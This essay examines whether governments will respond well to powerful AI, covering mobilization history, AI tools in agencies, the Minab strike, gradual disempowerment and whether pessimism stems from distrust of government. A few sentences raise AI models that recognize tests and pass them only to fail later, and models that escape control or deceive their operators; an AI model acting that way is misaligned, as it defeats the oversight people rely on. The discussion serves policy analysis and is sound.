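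Governments have often used emergency powers to restrict activity as well as to build things. The War Production Board halted civilian car production in February 1942. In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to block exports of protective equipment and prevent hoarding. The act also shields companies from antitrust law when they coordinate at the government's request, which is relevant to Amodei's complaint that developers cannot easily agree to slow down together. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same act to require developers to report their safety tests.

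The law can therefore serve either purpose, and much depends on which one officials choose first. The United States began the Manhattan Project as insurance against a German bomb, but continued it after that danger had passed and used the weapon against Japan. A goal is hard to change once thousands of people are working towards it. Within a year of the war's end, Washington offered to put the new technology under international control, but only after the bomb had been built.

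Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was in 1939 and 2020. He is not confident that it would manage an intelligence explosion competently, but he thinks the alternative is worse. A reader who accepts his whole forecast therefore has reason to expect the government to put a lot of money and effort into its response, but much less reason to expect that response to be careful.

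### The threats that brought no mobilization

The mobilizations described so far are famous because they happened, and judging from famous cases makes governments look more responsive than they are. Suppose governments mobilize after 20 of every 100 serious warnings, and people remember 90% of the mobilizations but only 10% of the warnings that led nowhere. They will remember 18 mobilizations and 8 failures to mobilize, and conclude that governments mobilize after 69% of serious warnings.

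The same problem affects the delays in the table, since it can include only delays that ended. It can't include antibiotic resistance, where the delay continues. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and resistant infections directly killed an estimated 1.27 million people worldwide in 2019. Companies earn little from a new antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve. A bill to have the US government pay for such drugs by subscription, first introduced in 2020, had not passed five years later.

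Antibiotic resistance meets most of the conditions in the table. Experts broadly agree that the world needs new drugs and more careful use of old ones, money is a large part of the problem, scientists know how to look for antibiotics, and no country gains a competitive advantage from another's caution. But it lacks a sudden, visible disaster, and studying only successes could not have shown how much that condition matters.

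New Orleans allows a closer comparison because the threat stayed the same but became more visible. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane that would flood the city and force a million people to leave. They knew that the levees might fail and knew how to build better ones, but Congress did not fund them. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people. Congress then funded about $14 billion of new defences, and engineers finished most of them within six years.

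## AI as a tool of government: could capable AI make institutions stronger?

Officials in New Orleans knew in 2004 what a strong hurricane could do to their city, but Congress did not give them the money for better levees. In other cases, governments respond badly because they have too few skilled people to read the evidence, draft the rules or inspect the companies. Powerful AI could do much of that work, since by definition it matches skilled people at most mental tasks. Expecting powerful AI might therefore be a reason to expect more competent governments as well as greater danger.

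If AI tools helped governments enough, expecting powerful AI would be a reason to expect stronger governance. In the invented takeoff example, the forecast still raised the chance of a weak response slightly, from 53% to 56%, even when a slower takeoff made the danger visible. If AI tools cut the chance of a weak response in that slower takeoff by another ten points, the overall chance would be 50%. That is below the original 53%, so the forecast would be a mild reason for optimism.

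### What AI could do at each step

Much of the work of noticing problems is reading documents. Developers now send the state of California summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of AI. A small state office could use an AI system to compare each summary, on the day it arrives, with the company's earlier summaries, its public statements and reports of incidents.

AI would speed up preparing laws more than agreeing on them. It can draft a bill, estimate its cost and find conflicts with existing law within hours, but a legislature divided over who should bear the cost of a rule will still be divided when it has a better draft. AI could also help rivals coordinate by finding terms that suit both sides and checking that each side keeps its word.

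Governments' shortage of staff is most obvious when they carry out their decisions. If AI-designed drugs overwhelm regulators, as Amodei expects, AI could also help regulators read the applications. But *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose fraud-detection system flagged firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the system's warnings.

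These differences limit how much time AI can save. The government in the earlier illustration needed 36 months, including 12 to reach agreement. Suppose, generously, that AI cut the other 24 months to eight. The government would then need 20 months, so if it had 24 months to act, it would finish four months early instead of a year late. But if the same progress in AI shortened the time available to 12 months, the government would finish eight months late.

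### Tools for forecasting, negotiation and inspection

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that such tools be built deliberately instead of waiting for the market to supply them. It gives high priority to forecasting systems, which could warn officials of new dangers. A system with a record of accurate forecasts might also bring rivals' expectations closer together, which could help prevent a race that starts only because one side thinks the danger is small.

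Negotiation tools could help when talks fail because the parties are short of time or afraid to reveal their positions. Suppose one developer would wait up to 60 days before using a new model and its rival would wait up to 40, but neither wants to name a figure first. Each could give its limit to a program in confidence, and the program could propose 40 days without disclosing either limit. This works only if some deal suits both sides, so it would fail if one developer refused to wait even a day.

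Forethought also suggests that AI systems could act as arms inspectors, because people might trust them not to leak what they saw. In 1963, the nuclear powers left underground tests out of their test ban treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

An AI inspector could make restraint the better choice in a race if it were accurate enough. In the version of the race game in which the loss from a disaster is twice the value of the prize, a player should hold back only if the rival is at least 80% likely to hold back too. Suppose a government puts that chance at 60%, and an AI inspector catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of rivals who comply. If the inspector reports no violation, the chance that the rival is complying rises to 0.54/0.58, or 93%, and the government should hold back. An inspector with the same rate of false accusations that caught only half of all violations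 would raise the chance to 73%, which is not enough.

Forethought thinks companies will eventually build whatever is profitable, so extra effort might bring forward the most obviously valuable tools by only weeks or months, but less fashionable ones by years. Even a short gain could be important if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it was for. Unlike a slowdown, speeding up a tool does not need a rival's consent. People could do it by collecting training data, designing tests of the tool's quality, or persuading AI companies to give it computing power.

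Forethought warns that a small clique could use the same tools to take power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race in which groups extort one another with credible threats.

### Agencies that are easier to check

The law professor Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that governments need experts to regulate complicated things, but that judges, legislators and voters cannot easily follow what the experts do. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to this difficulty when the Supreme Court was considering a technical case on air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

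American law has dealt with the problem by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and the amount of paperwork has grown. One agency recently took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. At three minutes each, reading the comments would take 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's work.

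Since 2024, the Supreme Court has responded by moving power away from the agencies. It stopped deferring to their interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it ruled that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees with the court that government has become too hard to understand, but thinks these rulings make it less capable just as advanced AI requires government to do more.

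On this argument, AI could help with both problems because it makes complicated material easier to understand. An agency could use it to sort comments and claims. Courts and members of Congress could use it to question the agency's record and find the assumptions behind a decision.

Caputo proposes three changes in the law. For example, an agency that used AI to assess disability claims would keep a dossier on the system's purpose, versions, tests and monitoring. If it installed an update that in effect changed who qualified, it would have to follow the procedure for amending a rule. And a court reviewing its decisions would ask whether it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of simply trusting the agency's expertise. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

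Nobody has tried the whole scheme, and the rule about updates could be slow. At OpenAI's recent pace, an agency that spent three years on the procedure for one change of model would finish nine base models behind. Caputo would require the procedure only for changes that matter, so much depends on which changes judges decide matter.

### Hurricane forecasts

The best evidence that AI can make a government agency better at noticing threats comes from the US National Hurricane Center, which began using AI models in its daily work in 2025. Traditional models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The AI models learn from decades of past weather how pressure, wind and temperature change together, and run much faster.

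The Center publishes its forecast errors every year. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts of 2025 with the models' forecasts for the same storms. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), between the predicted and actual position of a storm's centre.

| Region and time ahead | Google DeepMind's AI model | Official forecast | Main US physics-based model |
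|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, three days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, five days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, three days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, five days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 159.1 |

The AI model's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had 18% less error than the official forecasts and 48% less than the physics-based model's. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, so a few unusual storms could have changed them. The AI model did better still in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September its track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days, while the two were about level on storm strength.

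The forecasters could see the AI model's output before issuing their own forecast, so the comparison does not test people against a machine. Official Atlantic track errors in 2025 were 5–14% below the average for the previous five years, but those errors had been falling for decades, and one season is not enough to show how much of the gain came from AI.

Forecasters also add consistency, which the error figures don't measure. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors, but its forecast track at first shifted erratically, far more than the Center's did. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that does not swing back and forth every six hours.

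The Center was unusually well placed to adopt AI because it had decades of practice testing new models and worked directly with Google on this one. Wallace Hogsett, its science and operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff spent 2024 and 2025 learning about the new tools and building trust in them. Forecasters also find out within days whether a forecast was wrong. If an AI system wrongly predicted that a developer would keep control of its models, no one would find out until it was too late.

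More accurate track forecasts also help with only one of the four steps. In October 2026 the DeepMind model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted a path towards Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Someone still had to order evacuations and provide the buses and shelters.

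### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

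AI's role is disputed. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon still had not published its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

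Some of these explanations could be true together. If the military's records gave the building's former use, a program that worked perfectly would still have produced the wrong target. A person could also have approved the strike without checking it properly. If an analyst needed three hours to verify a target, verifying 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 analysts each working 24 hours, and a military that had cut its staff might be tempted to accept the program's answer.

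The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. If the officials are right, the AI let the military act faster than its people could check its decisions, and the military had also cut the number of people who could check them. An agency that replaces its experts with AI may carry out decisions faster but notice its mistakes less often.

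The two agencies also differ in how openly they learn. The Hurricane Center scores every forecast and publishes the results. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the Bloomberg report. The military had still not officially acknowledged this by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), though it had tightened its targeting procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence. That could be a sensible remedy, but outsiders cannot tell whether it works without published results.

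Even a supplier may not know what its product did. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played in the strike. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that companies cannot police such uses in part because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

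### Stronger states and weaker citizens

A government can become more competent without becoming more careful or more answerable to its people. Bullock and colleagues describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor", an idea they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it crushes society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

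AI could make a government stronger or weaker. Cheap analysis of huge amounts of data would let a government watch everybody, which earlier governments could not afford to do. But if capable AI spreads widely, companies, criminals and other groups could overwhelm a state that has been slow to adopt it. Both could even happen within one government, with police who can watch everybody and a regulator that cannot keep up with the companies it oversees. More capacity for surveillance would do little to make powerful AI safe.

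*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the deeper problem is that AI could weaken governments' reasons to serve their citizens. Governments do so partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. The paper compares a state that runs on AI to one that lives on oil money, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their work. Rivalry with other states, lower costs and the promise of obedient staff would push governments to replace people with AI, even if no AI system ever sought power.

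They describe a milder and a worse version of the result. In the milder one, people might live well, with efficient services and little crime, but have less and less influence over decisions. In the worse one, the state might stop meeting even their basic needs.

The argument also bears on whether such a state would restrain AI. Suppose a slowdown would cut AI companies' profits, and so their taxes, by a fifth. If those companies paid 5% of the government's taxes, the slowdown would cost it 1% of its tax revenue. If they paid 60%, it would lose 12%, and a finance minister would have a much stronger reason to oppose the slowdown.

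Kulveit and colleagues offer little evidence that any of this has begun. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison, since a democracy that already has courts and elections may keep them after its tax base changes. Still, one check they describe is that soldiers can refuse orders, which an army of obedient machines would not do. This check worked in 2024, when several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse.

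Forethought proposes building checks into both AI systems and the law. AI systems write out their reasoning and leave records, so they could be easier to audit than officials. Forethought's policy ideas include requiring all government use of AI to be logged, automatically warning courts or congressional committees when a system behaves suspiciously, and training AI systems to follow the law as well as their instructions. Congress and the courts would need their own AI to use those records. Forethought acknowledges that some of these rules might slow governments' adoption of AI.

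### Digital governments and recorded AI failures

In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Xuechen Niu suspects that AI may make failures harder to see without making them rarer. The title refers to officials in imperial China who controlled what reached the emperor. In the best-known story, the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. The emperor kept the right to decide, but nobody would tell him the truth. Niu thinks AI systems that select and summarize documents and draft decisions could gain similar influence, because approving a polished draft takes much less effort than checking it.

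Niu tested one implication with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu measured digital government with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates, from 0 to 1, how much of a government's services the public can use online. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, recorded any incident in a country that year. Niu compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a steady trend across the years, and used the previous year's index score.

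A higher score went with a lower chance that the database had any incident. The coefficient was −1.004, so a rise of 0.1 in the index went with a fall of about ten percentage points. But with only ten countries the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A second method gave a clearer result in the same direction, but it could use only six of the countries because it drops any country that had an incident in every year or in none. In the years that had incidents, the index did not predict the number per person.

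Niu reads this cautiously, as a check on whether the idea is plausible. A country with no recorded incidents may be hiding its failures or may have prevented them, and the data don't show which. The test has other weaknesses. The index rates online services of every kind, such as tax forms, and doesn't measure governments' use of AI. The database includes failures by private companies, which a government's online forms are unlikely to conceal. And the United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than their number suggests.

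The cases are more persuasive than the statistics. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayments from people on welfare and left them to prove they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement wrongly treated parents receiving childcare benefits as rule-breakers. Both countries score very highly on digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before the public recognized its scale. The cases show that harm can exist even when few problems are reported, but not how often this happens, because Niu picked them for having gone wrong.

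Niu's remedies include making a system list the documents it left out, forcing officials to pause before they approve serious decisions, and requiring a written counter-argument to each draft. All of them take time, and speed is a large part of what governments hope to gain from AI, so an agency would have to choose which decisions deserve the delay.

### What the hopeful argument needs

To benefit from AI tools, governments would have to adopt them in time. US federal agencies have begun to do so, reporting 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact". But the inventory does not show that any of these uses works, and agencies have been losing expert staff in the same period. Even with expert staff, the Hurricane Center took about two years to trust its new models. In a takeoff of a few months, governments could count only on tools they already used when it began.

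Government institutions would also need access to strong models. Even with Google as a partner, the Hurricane Center did not have the DeepMind model for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives some parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Developers have their newest models even earlier. A regulator with weaker AI than the company it oversees is poorly placed to notice what the company does not tell it, especially when progress is fast.

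Trust in an AI tool depends on its track record. If its errors are independent, a tool has to be right about 300 times in a row before anyone can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, but forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 538 independent ones would. A treaty inspector might see only a handful of suspected violations in a decade, too few to establish such a record. For tools that watch other AI systems, even a good record could mislead, because a model that recognizes tests could pass them and then fail when it mattered.

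Finally, governments must gain at least as much from their own AI as they lose to opponents who use AI. Suppose an agency used to take 30 days to install a security update and attackers took 40 days to exploit the weakness. If AI cuts the agency's time to three days and the attackers' time to three hours, the agency is ten times faster, but attackers can now exploit the weakness before it is fixed. The attackers of autumn 2026 did not have to hold a tender, test a tool for two seasons or answer to a court. Companies that oppose a rule could also use AI to flood an agency with comments and lawsuits, which would use up much of the time Caputo hopes to save.

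A takeoff of several years makes all four conditions easier to meet, because agencies could test tools, build a record and copy what worked elsewhere. Someone who expects a takeoff that slow has reason to lower their estimate of the chance of a weak response by a few percentage points, and by more if governments start before they need the help. In a fast takeoff, the developers and attackers who adopt AI first would gain the largest advantage. An agency that had not yet tested its tools would have to either trust them blindly or do without them.

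## Evidence or prior distrust of government?

People who doubt that agencies will test AI tools in time, or use them carefully, are relying on their opinion of agencies, which many of them formed long before they thought about AI. In a reply to Barnett's 2023 essay, JWS suggested that the Bay Area rationalists leaned libertarian, which amounts to charging that they carried such an opinion into their AI forecasts.

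In a later comment, JWS made the narrower point that many projections of AI risk leave out any reaction by society that might slow AI down. JWS's examples were two models of AI progress from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. These omissions don't establish distrust of government, since a modeller may leave politics out because it is hard to put into an equation. Supporting the charge would take evidence of what the early writers thought of government.

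### What early AI-risk writers said about government

In Cato Unbound (2011), an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist", meaning someone who wants the state to do very little. He said this rested chiefly on a factual belief that bright policy ideas are botched or have unforeseen side effects about 90% of the time, and do more harm than good most of the time. His examples included subsidies for corn ethanol and a ban on marijuana alongside legal tobacco.

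Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for a decade by 2011, so the essay cannot show that his distrust of government came first, but it does show that he had reasons for it that did not depend on AI.

LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, has surveyed its users' politics on and off since 2009. The share calling themselves libertarian was 45% in 2009, 32% in 2011, 25% in 2014, 34% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. The 2022 figure comes from *2022 Survey Results*, which had only 165 answers. The organizers changed the list of options over the years, so the trend is rough. Even 25% is high compared with the wider effective altruism movement, on whose forum JWS was writing. In a 2024 survey of about 2,000 people in that movement, 7% were libertarian and 70% leaned left.

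JWS was right that the community tilted libertarian, but the tilt could explain only part of its pessimism. Suppose that 80% of libertarians and 50% of everyone else expect weak governance. A community that is 45% libertarian would then contain 63.5% pessimists, and one that is 7% libertarian would contain 52.1%, a difference of about 11 points. Also, most of the readers surveyed never published a forecast, and their political labels don't show what they expected governments to do about AI.

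*Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) comes closer to that question. Muehlhauser collected stated opinions on whether the world's leaders would handle AI well, and warned that they weren't a representative sample of any group. The pessimists mostly gave reasons that have little to do with libertarianism. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought any last-minute effort to slow AI down would probably come too late. Ken Taylor, a philosopher at Stanford, expected people to make a mess of AI because they make a mess of everything.

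The economist James Miller feared a race between the United States and China, but he thought private companies were no safer. He compared their investors to a gambler who learns that the world will end if a certain long-shot horse loses. The gambler bets everything on that horse, because if it loses, his money won't matter. Someone who merely preferred markets to the state would be unlikely to make this argument.

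Some of the optimists came from the same circles. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, argued that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Christiano expected it to become fairly clear that human-level AI was coming, perhaps years in advance, and expected governments to grow more concerned as it did. In November 2026 he doubted that governance was mature enough to respond properly. That doubt is hard to attribute to an inherited attitude, because he was once one of the optimists and has since worked on AI safety for the US government.

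One commenter wondered whether anyone in the collection had met a politician, and quoted Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had met several. Brin found them thoughtful and well-meaning, but thought they spent 90% of their effort fighting the other party.

### Why the origin of a belief matters

Someone who distrusts governments for bad reasons may still be right that they will mishandle AI, and the only way to find out is to examine the arguments. The origin of the prediction matters because a prediction based on distrust should not be counted as evidence separate from that distrust.

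Suppose someone puts the chance of a weak government response to AI at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, because they distrust government in general. They then write a detailed scenario about powerful AI in which regulators respond weakly, as the writer expects them to. If the writer counts the scenario as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 7 to 3 again, the odds become 49 to 9, or about 84%. But the writer has learned nothing new about AI or regulators, so the figure should still be 70%.

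Agreement among like-minded people can mislead in the same way. If someone would predict a weak government response whatever the facts, their prediction is no evidence that one is coming. If a forecaster instead predicts a weak response 80% of the time when one is coming and 40% of the time when it is not, that prediction should raise an undecided listener's probability of a weak response from 50% to 67%. Hearing the same prediction from ten forecasters who took their view of government from the same few essays should raise it little further.

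### Doing nothing and acting badly

Distrust of government can support a forecast that governments will do nothing about AI, as JWS took the rationalists to think, or that they will regulate it hastily and badly, as Barnett expected. Barnett quoted a joke about officials in a crisis: they must do something, this is something, so they must do this. He also quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that regulators are too cautious about new technology because deaths from regulation go unnoticed, while a few deaths from the technology are visible. By that reasoning, someone who distrusts government should expect too many rules on AI.

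A forecast of weak governance is hard to disprove if both inaction and hasty regulation would confirm it. The right remedy also depends on which outcome is expected. Campaigners should press for action of any kind if governments will do nothing, but should work on the quality of the rules, as Barnett advised, if governments will act hastily.

JWS pointed out that views about AI affect whether bad rules or AI itself is the more serious worry. Someone who expects powerful AI soon and thinks it extremely hard to control has little to lose from a bad rule, because they expect disaster with or without it. For someone who expects control to be fairly easy, a rule that backfires could be a greater danger than the AI.

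The record since 2023 fits neither forecast well. Governments have acted, but the EU took more than three years over its main law and then postponed the strictest parts, and Washington has relied mostly on voluntary promises. So far governments have tended to act late and require little. Someone who distrusts the state might have expected this, but rivalry with China, lobbying by companies and divided legislatures explain it at least as well. No AI disaster has yet frightened a legislature as the September 11 attacks did, so the forecast of hasty rules could still come true.

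### What trust in government tracks

Distrust of government is now common even among people without a libertarian background. Bell (2025) found in the Pew Research Center report *Public Trust in Government* that 17% of Americans trusted Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 77% in 1964.

People in other rich countries are less distrustful, though not by a wide margin. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers 33 member countries, most surveyed in autumn 2025. On average, 40% of people trusted their national government and 43% did not. A similar share, 42%, thought their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, so many people may have been giving their general opinion of the government. Only 32% thought their government would refuse a corporation that wanted a policy harmful to society.

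The United States did not take part. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world* asked Americans the same question in spring 2026 and found that 27% trusted the federal government, which would rank 31st of 39 countries.

Much of this distrust depends on who is in power. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who trusted Washington in four Pew polls.

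| Poll | President | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Trump | 12% | 28% | 20% |
| April 2021 | Biden | 36% | 9% | 24% |
| May 2024 | Biden | 35% | 11% | 22% |
| September 2025 | Trump | 9% | 26% | 17% |

The partisan gap is even wider for trust in the executive branch. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports that 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted it in September 2025. In the 1970s the average gap was 26 points. Both groups were judging the same officials in the same month, so their answers cannot mainly measure how well those officials did their jobs.

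Perceptions of corruption have also changed with the presidency. According to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026), the share of Democrats who held that view rose from 76% to 91% within a year.

Trust can even rise after a failure. In January 2001, 31% of Americans trusted Washington. In early October, less than a month after it had failed to prevent the worst terrorist attacks in the country's history, 60% did. (Different pollsters took the two polls, but others also recorded a sharp rise.)

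Trust may also lag behind improvements in performance. In Greece, unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the economy grew faster than the euro area average. Yet trust in the Greek government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to ot.gr (2026). The OECD suggests that people may be slow to notice improvements, especially after a crisis as deep as Greece's in the 2010s.

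The OECD finds that, across its member countries, people who think their government uses the best evidence are more likely to trust it. This is weaker support for a link between trust and performance than it seems, because the same people answered both questions, and someone who likes the government for any reason will tend to rate it well on both.

Polls are therefore poor evidence that governments will fail at AI. A better guide is whether agencies meet deadlines, find violations and correct their own errors. Distrust could still make failure more likely. The OECD notes that trusted governments find it easier to pass reforms without relying heavily on enforcement. A government that few people trust will have more trouble persuading the public that a pause in AI is worthwhile.

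Americans' trust also varies by level of government. In Gallup's poll, 59% trusted their state government and 65% their local one. States have passed AI laws while Congress has not, so doubts based on the federal government's record don't automatically apply to California's.

Some people, though, distrust institutions more generally. Average confidence in 14 American institutions was 27% in June 2026, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). Pollsters at Marquette University found that people who distrust the federal government also lack confidence in many other institutions, and that AI companies were among the lowest rated. Someone with this outlook has no more reason to rely on companies' voluntary restraint than on government rules.

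### The optimists' own attitudes

Optimists can also bring prior opinions of government, or interests that make one opinion convenient. An AI company gains if people believe that governments will notice any danger in time, because that belief makes it easier to justify building more capable systems. The company can also gain from the opposite belief, since officials who understand nothing about AI seem unfit to write rules for it. A company reveals its interest when its opinion of officials changes with the proposal, for example if it calls them too ignorant to license its training runs but competent enough to investigate an accident afterwards.

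National pride can also take the place of evidence in the argument for racing. An American who wants the United States to build powerful AI first usually assumes that Washington would use it more responsibly than Beijing would. There are good reasons to prefer a government that voters can remove. But only 4% of Democrats trusted the executive branch in 2025, under a Republican president, and only about 9% of Republicans did in 2024, under a Democratic one. Advocates of racing should therefore check whether they would still find the argument convincing with the other party in the White House.

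Other optimists trust experts and leaders. In *Elites and AI*, Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that this tendency would grow. The quoted passage gives no evidence for either claim, so they are as much a prior attitude as distrust of the state is.

Sinick also expected people to check risks more carefully in future than the Manhattan Project's physicists did. He wrote that they did little double-checking before dismissing the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Commenters replied that the physicists had done the calculations before the first test, though the formal report is dated August 1946, a year after the test. Sinick may therefore have underrated them. The episode is still only limited reassurance about AI, because nobody can yet calculate in advance whether a new model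 will escape control.

### Tests for separating evidence from attitude

A pessimist about institutions should be able to forecast the results of policies that have nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky's figure of 90% is specific enough to check. Someone could list ten new policies, agree with a sceptic on what would count as success, and wait for the results. If each policy really had a 90% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, there would be only about a 1% chance that four or more succeeded. The same test applies to an optimist who expects 60% to succeed, since there would then be only about a 0.2% chance of one success or none.

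Harrison Durland, another commenter on Barnett's essay, asked for a list of past cases in which politicians talked a lot about a problem, to see how often real action followed. He worried that any action on AI would come late, be diluted, or address less serious risks. Such a list would help because optimists in 2023 could point mostly to summits and hearings. It would show whether the forecaster's starting point was sound, but even a good record on ordinary policy would not settle the matter, because a fast takeoff or a race would put institutions under unusual pressure.

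Pessimists about governance can check how much of their pessimism comes from the AI forecast by estimating the chance of a weak response if AI never becomes much more capable than it is today. If they put it at 70%, compared with 75% if powerful AI is coming, the forecast adds only five points, and they need other evidence for the rest. Optimists can do the same. Someone who gives a weak response a 30% chance either way should be able to explain why the forecast makes no difference.

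People who answer both questions in a row may adjust the second answer to look consistent. Researchers could avoid this by asking a random half of respondents about a world with weak AI and the other half about a world with powerful AI.

Pessimists should be able to name a government response that would make them less pessimistic. Yudkowsky did so in 2011, when he wrote that he would stop being a libertarian in a world where good policy ideas usually achieved their aims and economies grew faster as governments did more. His condition is candid, but it is so broad that no single decision about AI could come close to meeting it.

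Without a narrower standard, people can read the same event in opposite ways. In November 2023 Britain's new AI Safety Institute said it would develop tests for models that deceive their operators. SammyDMartin thought this refuted the prediction that policymakers would not worry about deception, because a major government was paying for such tests before anyone had seen a case of it. Greg Colbourn replied that he was more worried that leaders at Britain's AI summit that month had not considered a moratorium.

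Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, so people can decide now how the outcome would change their estimates. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a weak response at 70%, and thinks the companies have a 50% chance of keeping the promise if the response is going to be weak and an 80% chance if it is not. The pessimist's estimate should then fall to about 59% if the companies keep the promise and rise to about 85% if they break it. Someone who would stay at 70% either way should say which later event would change their estimate, such as a federal law that makes the audits compulsory.
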